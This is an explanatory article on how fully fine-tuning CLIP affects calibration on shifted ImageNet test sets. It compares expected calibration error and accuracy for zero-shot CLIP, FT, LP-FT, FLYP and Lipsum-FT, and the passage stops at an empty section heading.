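# Calibration under distribution shift when CLIP is fully fine-tuned

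## CLIP classifiers, shifted ImageNet test sets and the measurement of calibration

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that matches images with text. Given a photograph and a list of class names, it returns a probability for each name, and the highest probability is its confidence in its answer. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. A hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a physician relies on calibration, because the physician won't see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

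CLIP can classify images without any training on the specific task. Users who want higher accuracy usually fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled images from their own task. The standard test case is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on which fine-tuning raises accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on pictures of the same objects from another source, and according to *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) it mostly makes the model overconfident. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proposes CaRot, a method meant to preserve both accuracy and calibration on such pictures. How well it succeeds depends on the test images and on how one measures calibration.

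### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has an image encoder, which is either a convolutional network (ResNet) or a Vision Transformer (ViT), and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and a linear projection at the end maps that vector into a space shared by both encoders. The model rescales the projected vectors to length one, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Their contrastive loss falls as an image becomes more similar to its own text and less similar to every other text in the batch.

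Classification reuses this skill. One writes a caption for every class, encodes the captions, and picks the class whose caption lies closest to the image. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, write the score, or logit, of class $c$ for image $x$ as

$$L_c(x) = 100\cdot\frac{E_{\text{im}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{lang}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\text{im}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{lang}}(c)\rVert}$$

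and a softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{L_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j(x)}}.$$

The factor of 100, called the logit scale, was learned during pre-training and not fitted to ImageNet. It started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. The scale strongly affects confidence because it multiplies small differences in similarity. If the captions for two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 with an image, the logits are 30 and 27, and the softmax gives the first class 95%. With a scale of 50, the first class would get 82%, and the predicted class would not change.

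The wording of the captions also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" is both a bird and a machine), and the texts in CLIP's training data were mostly full sentences. Radford and colleagues found that using the single template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Researchers now usually write 80 captions per class from 80 templates and average their text vectors into one class vector, as Oh and colleagues do.

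Those averaged vectors form a matrix with one column per class, and multiplying an image vector by that matrix gives the class scores. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore a linear classifier on top of an image encoder, though its weights, unusually, come from text rather than labelled images. This structure also makes it easy to fine-tune.

### What full fine-tuning updates

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) write the classifier as $f(x) = g(x)^\top W$, where $g$ is the image encoder and $W$ the matrix of class vectors. Standard full fine-tuning starts from the text-derived $W$ and minimises cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class, over the ImageNet training set. It updates every weight in $g$ and $W$ but no longer uses the text encoder. Contrastive methods such as CaRot update both the image and text encoders.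 Methods that need less compute train only $W$, or learn a few extra input vectors and leave the network frozen.

The training loss is computed only on ImageNet photographs. A feature that separates those photographs lowers the loss whether or not it also works on drawings, and damaging the representation of drawings does not raise it. Wortsman and colleagues found that more aggressive fine-tuning, for instance with a larger learning rate, improves ImageNet accuracy more but can greatly reduce accuracy elsewhere. They also found that ImageNet accuracy alone cannot identify the settings that avoid this drop. Even training only $W$ reduced accuracy under shift. For CLIP's best model, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%.

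Fine-tuning CLIP can raise accuracy on some shifted test sets and lower it on others. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the mid-sized CLIP ViT-B/16 in the standard way, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.33% to 81.53%. Accuracy also rose by almost ten points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the training images, but it fell from 77.71% to 70.14% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. An average over the test sets hides these differences, so it helps to know what each set contains.

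### The five shifted test sets

Data from the distribution used for fine-tuning, here ImageNet, is called in-distribution (ID). Images of the same kinds of object from another source or in another style are out-of-distribution (OOD). Papers on fine-tuning CLIP mostly use the same five OOD sets.

- ImageNet-V2 is the mildest. Its makers collected 10,000 new photographs for the same 1,000 classes and followed the original labelling protocol closely.
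- ImageNet-R ("renditions") holds 30,000 images of art, cartoons, sculptures and the like, for 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with sketches and covers all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied scenes. Only 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes. Its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong, so the set is hard by construction.

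For test sets that contain only some of the ImageNet classes, researchers usually discard the logits of the missing classes before computing confidence or accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) do this for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Reducing the choice from 1,000 classes to 200 makes the task easier and changes the confidences as well as the accuracy. This is presumably one reason zero-shot CLIP scores higher on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. The "OOD average" in most papers weights the five sets equally, regardless of size.

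These are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images after taking or drawing them. ImageNet-C, the common synthetic counterpart, consists of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and compression artefacts, each at five severities.

The formal model behind all this is covariate shift. Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its label. Under covariate shift the two domains share the rule that connects images to labels and differ in which images occur:

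$$P_{\text{ID}}(Y\mid X) = P_{\text{OOD}}(Y\mid X), \qquad P_{\text{ID}}(X) \neq P_{\text{OOD}}(X).$$

It is reasonable to assume that moving from ImageNet to these test sets changes the kinds of images but not how a given image should be labelled. A sketch of a lemon is still a lemon, even though sketches are rare in ImageNet. However, the test sets differ from ImageNet in more than style. Three of them leave out most of the classes, which changes the mix of labels, and the images in ImageNet-A were chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

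### Expected calibration error

Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class and $\hat p$ the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test set can check this directly, because hardly any two images receive exactly the same confidence. The standard workaround sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size:

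$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the number of test images. An invented example with 1,000 images and three bins shows how the formula works, and what happens when accuracy drops by 20 points in every bin while the confidences stay the same.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy, ID | Gap, ID | Accuracy, shifted | Gap, shifted |
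|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

On the ID data the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.052. On the shifted data it is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.232. The model's probabilities are the same in both columns, so the ECE rose only because the model was wrong more often.

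Calibration and accuracy are therefore linked under shift. To keep its ECE steady, a model has to lower its confidence by about as much as its accuracy falls, without having seen the new kind of image. Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between calibration error and classification error across OOD sets, and in some model families a simple power law fits the relationship well. Some correlation is expected because random noise in a model's outputs increases both errors.

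Published accuracy and ECE figures show that zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence is lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet. ECE is always at least the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 0.6833 and an ECE of 0.0570, so its mean confidence is at least 0.626. On ImageNet-Sketch, its accuracy is 0.4826 and its ECE is 0.0850, so its mean confidence is at most 0.568. Between the two datasets, accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, mean confidence falls by at least 5.8 points, and ECE rises by less than 0.03. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet can be far worse calibrated. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports uncorrected models with an ECE above 0.55 on ImageNet-Sketch.

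A low ECE on OOD data can still be misleading. Minderer and colleagues describe a family of models that is underconfident on ImageNet and whose ECE improves as the images get worse, because accuracy falls toward the models' low confidence. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is correct on 58% of images and assigns 58% confidence to every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which images to check.

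### Temperature scaling and other measures

Some miscalibration is only a matter of scale, and temperature scaling corrects exactly that. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\bigl(L(x)/T\bigr).$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers normally fit $T$ on held-out ID data by maximising the likelihood of the correct labels, although Oh and colleagues choose the value that gives the lowest ID ECE. For CLIP, this means changing the logit scale. Levine and colleagues found best temperatures of around 1.55 and 1.35 for two CLIP models. At 1.55, the 95% in the two-class example above becomes 87%. Since the same $T$ applies to every image, it corrects an error that all images share, and a value fitted on ImageNet may not suit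 sketches.

Researchers have several alternatives to plain ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\bigl(p_c(x_n) - \mathbb{1}[y_n = c]\bigr)^2.$$

This metric needs no bins, and in expectation a model can only minimise it by reporting the true probabilities. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) suggest it as a way to avoid ECE's dependence on binning and sensitivity to small test sets. However, it also rewards accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found it so closely correlated with classification error that they subtracted the part that error predicts before comparing models.

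Adaptive ECE uses the same formula as ECE but sets the bins so that each contains the same number of images. Class-wise ECE uses the probabilities the model gives to every class, not just the top prediction. It computes a calibration error for each class and averages over classes. *General Response*, Oh and colleagues' replies to the reviewers of an earlier version of the CaRot paper, reports all three for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet the ECE is 0.0570, the adaptive ECE 0.0561 and the class-wise ECE 0.0020. Averaged over the shifted sets, they are 0.0736, 0.0729 and 0.0115. The adaptive ECE is close to the ordinary ECE in both cases. The class-wise figures are not comparable with ordinary ECE because most of the 1,000 probabilities for any image are close to zero, which puts them on a different scale.

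Minderer and colleagues weighed differences in ECE against differences in accuracy by simulating a user who receives one penalty for each error and another for each image passed to a human. For most penalty values and most pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty, even when its calibration was somewhat worse. But the ECEs in those comparisons differed by at most 0.03. Fine-tuning can change CLIP's ECE on shifted images by several times that amount, so the result does not settle the choice between fine-tuned models.

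### What the number of bins does

The ECE estimate has two opposing biases that depend on the number of bins. With few bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions fall in the same bin and cancel, which makes ECE too low. With many bins, each bin holds few images, so its measured accuracy is noisy, and the absolute value in the formula counts noise in either direction as error, which makes ECE too high.

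In a bin of $n$ images with true accuracy $a$, sampling noise gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. If the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A are split into 100 equal bins of 75, and accuracy is about one half, a perfectly calibrated model will have an average gap between confidence and measured accuracy of about 0.046 from chance alone. With ten bins of 750, the gap is about 0.015. For the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the gaps are about 0.018 with 100 bins and 0.006 with ten. The noise is greatest when accuracy is near one half, as CLIP's is on several of the shifted sets.

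Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned a set of ResNets on ImageNet and then temperature-scaled them. Across these models, ECE was nearly linear in classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the slope was positive or negative. One could therefore conclude from the same models that more accurate networks are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues advise reading ECE and accuracy together, since the choice of bins rarely changes which models do well on both.

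A reviewer noticed that Oh and colleagues' zero-shot ECE values for CLIP on ImageNet-V2, -R and -A did not match those of Minderer and colleagues. *General Response* attributes the mismatch to the number of bins, 10 against 100, and to different backbones, ViT-B/16 in one study and ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 in the other. It adds that Minderer and colleagues may not have averaged over prompt templates. Of these differences, the backbone can easily matter most. With the binning held fixed, Oh and colleagues measured a zero-shot ECE on ImageNet-A of 0.0967 for ViT-B/16 and 0.2048 for ResNet-50. That gap is more than twice the chance error just calculated for 100 bins.

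### The zero-shot baseline

The figures below are the baseline that a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 has to improve on. They appear next to a more recent measurement of the same model from *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), a study of methods that adapt CLIP at test time.

| Test set | Accuracy, Oh and colleagues | ECE, Oh and colleagues | Accuracy, *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* | ECE, *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* |
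|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.33% | 0.0570 | – | – |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.93% | 0.0548 | 60.86% | 0.0314 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.71% | 0.0541 | 73.97% | 0.0354 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95% | 0.0967 | 47.83% | 0.0833 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26% | 0.0850 | 46.10% | 0.0487 |
| ObjectNet | 54.17% | 0.0780 | – | – |
| Average of the five shifts | 58.39% | 0.0736 | – | – |

Accuracy drops by ten points from ImageNet to the average of the shifted test sets, while ECE rises by only 0.017. The larger ViT-L/14 reaches 70.93% accuracy on the shifted sets, 12.5 points more than ViT-B/16, but its ECE of 0.0711 is practically the same as the smaller model's.

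The 2026 study measured lower calibration errors throughout. On the four sets that both studies cover, its average is 0.050, against 0.073 for Oh and colleagues. Its accuracies are also lower, which would be consistent with using a single prompt template instead of 80, but the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. *General Response* reports another zero-shot run on the same four sets with almost the same average accuracy as the 2026 study (57.20% against 57.19%) but an ECE of 0.0712. The cause of the remaining 0.02 difference is unclear, though binning is one candidate. An ECE difference of 0.02 between two papers may mean nothing in practice, while the same difference within one paper, measured with one protocol, is more trustworthy.

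Researchers have disagreed about whether zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated since the first measurements. Minderer and colleagues judged it well calibrated given its accuracy, while Levine and colleagues called it miscalibrated. The two verdicts are compatible because Levine and colleagues tested versions with other pre-training data. They measured an average ECE of between 0.03 and 0.07 for transformer models pre-trained on LAION, a public collection of 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs, and nearly 0.27 for ResNet-50 models pre-trained on sets of 12 and 15 million. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) also identified the source and quantity of training data as the key factors, and found some CLIP models less well calibrated than standard classifiers. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) attributed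 CLIP's reputation for good calibration mainly to models trained on OpenAI's own 400 million pairs, and reported that models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were significantly worse calibrated than standard ones. The baseline of 0.0736 therefore applies to one well-trained set of weights, and a user who fine-tunes another version of CLIP may have much less calibration to lose.

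## How standard fine-tuning, LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT change confidence

When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with standard fine-tuning (FT), its average ECE on the five shifted test sets rose from 0.0736 to 0.2186. They compared FT with three robust fine-tuning methods, which aim to raise ImageNet accuracy without losing accuracy elsewhere. LP-FT starts fine-tuning from a different classifier, FLYP changes the loss, and Lipsum-FT adds a penalty to FT's loss. None of the three includes a calibration term, but each left ViT-B/16 better calibrated under shift than FT did. Much of the overconfidence comes from cross-entropy, the loss that FT, LP-FT and Lipsum-FT all use.

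### Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence

FT trains the text-derived class vectors $W$ and the image encoder's weights $\theta$ together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta, W) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_y(x), \qquad p(x) = \text{softmax}\bigl(g_\theta(x)^\top W\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the training images $x$ and their labels $y$. For one image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c(x) - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$. This is zero for every class only if the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which would take an infinitely large gap between the logits. So an image that the model already classifies correctly still produces a gradient, and following it makes the model more confident.

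One way to follow that gradient is to make all logits larger. Multiplying every logit by a factor $s$ does not change any predicted class, and at $s=1$ the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{ds} = \sum_{(x,y)} \Bigl(\sum_c p_c(x)\,L_c(x) - L_y(x)\Bigr).$$

A larger scale lowers the loss on a correctly classified image, because $L_y$ is larger than the weighted average of the logits, and raises the loss on a badly misclassified one. The scale stops growing when these effects cancel out over the training set.

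Suppose there are only two classes and the logits always differ by 3, so the model is always 95.3% confident. Doubling the logits raises its confidence to 99.8%. This lowers the loss on a correct answer from 0.049 to 0.002 but raises the loss on a wrong one from 3.05 to 6.00. The increase from one mistake cancels the decrease from about 64 correct answers, so doubling lowers the total loss only if the model is right on more than 98.5% of the images. A large network can reach that accuracy on training images it has seen many times. On new photographs, where it is right about 80% of the time, the doubled logits make it far too confident, and even more so on sketches.

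Temperature scaling usually sets the same balance using held-out images, on which the model makes mistakes at its normal rate. During training, the scale instead adjusts to an error rate that keeps shrinking and that the model won't match on other data.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* followed this process epoch by epoch. On classes absent from training, accuracy changed only gradually. After an early optimum, ECE rose with the distance between the model's logits and those of the original CLIP. The experiment tested new classes rather than new image styles, but it shows that confidence keeps changing after accuracy has mostly settled.

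### LP-FT and feature distortion

LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains only the classifier on frozen features, then trains the whole network starting from that classifier. Both stages minimise cross-entropy.

LP-FT was a response to the loss of accuracy under distribution shift caused by full fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85% against 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% against 66%). They attributed the lower OOD accuracy to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features of images that resemble the training data more than those of other images, although the same classifier is used for both.

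The proof uses a linear network $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, in which $B$ extracts features and $v$ classifies them. The gradient with respect to $B$ is zero in any direction in which the training data do not vary. An invented example shows the consequence. The input is $(x_1, x_2)$, and the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pre-training has produced one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The classifier $v$ multiplies this feature and starts at zero. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with the answer 2, so $x_2$ is always zero during training.

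- Linear probing raises $v$ to 2. The output is then $2x_1 + 2x_2$, which is correct everywhere.
- Fine-tuning moves $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. The training answer is right, but $b_2$ is still 1, and for the shifted input $(0, 1)$ the model returns 1.25 instead of 2.
- LP-FT begins its second stage at $v = 2$ and $b_1 = 1$. The training error is already zero, so nothing moves.

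Kumar and colleagues found that, in real networks, LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did. LP-FT was also one percentage point more accurate on ID data and ten points more accurate on OOD data.

It is less clear that CLIP needs this remedy. The proof assumes a classifier that starts at random or fixed values, whereas FT on CLIP starts from text-derived class vectors that already work well. A formula in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) makes the role of the starting classifier explicit. When the network changes little enough to be treated as linear, one training step moves the features $\phi$ of an input $x$ by

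$$\phi_1(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting classifier, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the true label of training example $i$ and the predicted probabilities. The kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a change made for $x_i$ also affects $x$. Linear probing shrinks the gaps $\delta_i$, which reduces the movement, but if it also produces a classifier with larger weights, those weights increase the movement.

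In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) tested the theory on CLIP's Vision Transformers and found that it did not fit. Standard fine-tuning (FT) did not change the features of training-like images more than those of shifted images, and on one benchmark it changed the shifted ones more. LP-FT changed the features less than FT did, but it was less accurate under shift. For ViT-B/16, average accuracy over ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch was 53.3% with LP-FT and 57.1% with FT. The linear probe reached only 54.4%, against 59.3% for zero-shot CLIP, so in these experiments the first stage of LP-FT replaced a robust classifier with a less robust one.

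Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, found the opposite order on the same model, with LP-FT averaging 60.5% and FT 54.8% over all five shifted sets. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay, whereas Nam and colleagues used the same learning rate for every starting classifier. This difference may explain the reversal, though neither paper tests it.

The second stage of LP-FT minimises the same loss as FT, and nothing stops the logits from growing. If LP-FT is better calibrated, it must be because it starts from a different point or trains the encoder for less time. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) ranked linear probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT across several datasets. LP-FT came first on both ID and OOD accuracy. However, plain fine-tuning ranked above it on OOD calibration and linear probing ranked above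 it on ID calibration, so protecting the features evidently doesn't guarantee good confidence estimates.

### FLYP

FLYP (finetune like you pretrain) continues CLIP's own training on the new task. Each step takes a batch of labelled images, writes a caption for each label from a randomly chosen template, and updates both encoders with the contrastive loss. For $B$ pairs of images $I_i$ and captions $T_i$, with encoder outputs $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ rescaled to length one, Goyal and colleagues write it as

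$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{\bar f(I_i)\cdot \bar g(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\bar f(I_i)\cdot \bar g(T_j)}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{\bar f(I_i)\cdot \bar g(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\bar f(I_j)\cdot \bar g(T_i)}}.$$

CLIP multiplies each image-text similarity by the logit scale. FLYP has no separate classifier. After training, it encodes the class captions with the updated text encoder and classifies images exactly as zero-shot CLIP does.

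On ImageNet, FLYP reached 82.6% accuracy, against 81.4% for FT and 81.8% for LP-FT. On the shifted sets it averaged 60.2%, well above FT and about level with LP-FT. The 95% intervals over five runs were at most ±0.1 points. Goyal and colleagues then tested which part of the method was responsible. Training both encoders with cross-entropy, using the caption vectors as the classifier, did much worse on ImageNet than using the contrastive loss. Freezing the text encoder also hurt. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference. They concluded that the gain comes from matching the pre-training procedure exactly, and called the reason an open question.

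The contrastive loss still pushes the model towards higher confidence. Its first sum is a cross-entropy in which the "classes" are the captions in the batch, so even a correctly matched image produces a gradient that widens the gap between its caption's logit and the others. Because the vectors have length one, no logit can exceed the logit scale, whereas the class vectors in FT can grow without limit. This limit on the logits hardly matters in practice, because with CLIP's scale of 100, a difference in similarity of only 0.1 already gives a two-class confidence of 99.995%.

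The batch probably matters more. With 512 random images from 1,000 classes, a batch contains captions for about 400 classes on average. Each image is therefore compared with fewer wrong classes during training than at test time, so its loss becomes small sooner. This would somewhat weaken the pressure to raise confidence, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### Lipsum-FT

Nam and colleagues observed that fine-tuning the image encoder weakens its connection to the text encoder. To measure this effect, they generated 10,000 meaningless texts, each made of eight random tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. They then calculated how much fine-tuning changed the inner product between each image and each text, and called the mean squared change the energy gap. Across several fine-tuning methods, models with a smaller energy gap kept more of their accuracy under shift.

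Lipsum-FT turns this measurement into a penalty. It trains the image encoder and the classifier with cross-entropy, starting from the text-derived classifier, and keeps the text encoder $\mathcal{G}$ frozen. At every step it also draws $M$ random texts $t_m$ and adds

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mathcal{G}(t_m)\cdot g_\theta(x) - \mathcal{G}(t_m)\cdot g_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr)^2,$$

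where $\theta_0$ are the weights of the original image encoder. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in the image's features, the penalty equals $\tfrac12\Delta^\top C\Delta$ with $C = \frac1M\sum_m \mathcal{G}(t_m)\mathcal{G}(t_m)^\top$. It is a squared distance between the new and the old features that counts most in the directions where text vectors are large. Texts about the 1,000 classes would cover only some of these directions, while random texts cover more of what CLIP learned.

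The penalty adds to the loss when the encoder raises confidence by stretching features or pulling them apart. It does not apply to the classifier $W$, whose vectors can still grow, so cross-entropy still pushes confidence up, but through fewer weights.

### Accuracy and calibration on ViT-B/16

Oh and colleagues compared all four methods on CLIP ViT-B/16, training each for ten epochs with a batch size of 512. They used a learning rate of 3e-5 for FT and 1e-5 for FLYP. For LP-FT, they trained a randomly initialised classifier for five epochs at 1e-2 and then the whole network for five epochs at 3e-5, so its encoder was trained for half as many epochs as FT's. They took the other settings for Lipsum-FT from its original paper.

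| Test set | Zero-shot | FT | LP-FT | FLYP | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.33% | 81.53% | 82.47% | 82.69% | 83.30% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.93% | 71.66% | 72.71% | 72.73% | 73.60% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.71% | 70.14% | 72.84% | 71.35% | 75.90% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95% | 44.01% | 49.31% | 48.52% | 49.90% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26% | 49.11% | 50.28% | 49.84% | 51.40% |
| ObjectNet | 54.17% | 52.56% | 54.45% | 54.86% | 54.38% |
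| Average of the five shifts | 58.39% | 57.50% | 59.92% | 59.40% | 61.04% |

The robust fine-tuning methods LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT all have higher average accuracy than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted sets, while standard fine-tuning (FT) falls slightly below it. Much of the gain comes from ImageNet-V2, and none of the fine-tuned models matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. The calibration errors follow a different pattern from accuracy.

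| Test set | Zero-shot | FT | LP-FT | FLYP | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0570 | 0.0884 | 0.0505 | 0.0635 | 0.0384 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.0548 | 0.1468 | 0.0894 | 0.1171 | 0.0516 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.0541 | 0.1164 | 0.0613 | 0.0967 | 0.0426 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0967 | 0.3000 | 0.2051 | 0.2435 | 0.1290 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.0850 | 0.2544 | 0.1659 | 0.2200 | 0.1023 |
| ObjectNet | 0.0780 | 0.2753 | 0.2124 | 0.2383 | 0.1315 |
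| Average of the five shifts | 0.0736 | 0.2186 | 0.1468 | 0.1836 | 0.0914 |

Every fine-tuned model has a higher average ECE under shift than zero-shot CLIP. LP-FT's is twice as high, and FLYP's is two and a half times as high. On ImageNet itself, LP-FT and Lipsum-FT are better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, so a user who checked calibration only on ImageNet would conclude that LP-FT had improved it.

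FT is right on 44.01% of ImageNet-A and has an ECE of 0.300. If it is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is the sum of the two, about 74%. A calibrated model with that confidence would make roughly 1,950 mistakes on the 7,500 images, but FT makes about 4,200. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence on the same images is at most 59.6%, so fine-tuning made the model much more confident as well as less accurate.

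Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is between 48% and 52% for all five models, so this set isolates the effect of confidence. Assuming again that the fine-tuned models are overconfident in every bin, their mean confidences are about 75% for FT, 72% for FLYP, 67% for LP-FT and 62% for Lipsum-FT, compared with at most 57% for zero-shot CLIP. FT gained less than one point of accuracy over zero-shot CLIP but at least 17 points of confidence, so lower accuracy can't explain the loss of calibration on this set.

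### What the penalties do to calibration

Nam and colleagues measured ECE for FT, Lipsum-FT and four other methods that keep a fine-tuned CLIP close to the original. L2SP penalises the distance between the new and original weights. EMA uses a moving average of the weights during training, starting from the original ones. Knowledge distillation (KD) penalises differences from zero-shot CLIP's class probabilities, and CAR-FT does the same for probabilities about an image's context. The figures below for shifted data are averages over ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch, calculated from their results.

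| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2% | 0.019 | 59.3% | 0.046 |
| FT | 82.8% | 0.034 | 57.1% | 0.134 |
| L2SP | 82.9% | 0.033 | 57.3% | 0.131 |
| EMA | 83.0% | 0.027 | 58.0% | 0.120 |
| CAR-FT | 83.2% | 0.026 | 59.4% | 0.112 |
| KD | 83.1% | 0.007 | 59.6% | 0.073 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 0.008 | 62.7% | 0.064 |

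The absolute ECE values are lower than those of Oh and colleagues, but FT again nearly triples the zero-shot value. L2SP and EMA, which work on the weights, barely help. Of the fine-tuned models, Lipsum-FT has the lowest ECE under distribution shift and the highest accuracy.

KD is the most instructive row. Its accuracy under shift is practically the same as CAR-FT's, yet its calibration error is about a third lower. The loss explains why. Nam and colleagues gave the distillation term a weight of 0.1, which means that for each training image the combined loss is smallest when

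$$p_c(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[c=y] + 0.1\,p^{0}_c(x)}{1.1},$$

where $p^0$ are zero-shot CLIP's probabilities. If zero-shot CLIP gave the correct class 60%, the best value for the fine-tuned model is 96.4%. Beyond that point the gradient changes sign and lowers the confidence. Cross-entropy alone has no such point. A weak penalty on the probabilities can therefore do more for calibration than a penalty on the weights, because it gives confidence a finite target that depends on the image.

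The negative log-likelihood, which doesn't use bins, supports the same picture. It is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the test images. On ImageNet-Sketch, FT was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP (48.0% against 46.7%), but its negative log-likelihood was worse (2.550 against 2.245). FT's mistakes were so confident that the geometric average of the probability it gave the correct class was about 8%, against 11% for zero-shot CLIP.

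Nam and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of images of the same kinds of objects in several styles, and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. ECE on the photographs barely changed (0.025 before FT and 0.024 after), while the average over the other four styles rose from 0.044 to 0.158. Lipsum-FT held the increase to 0.081.

### ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14

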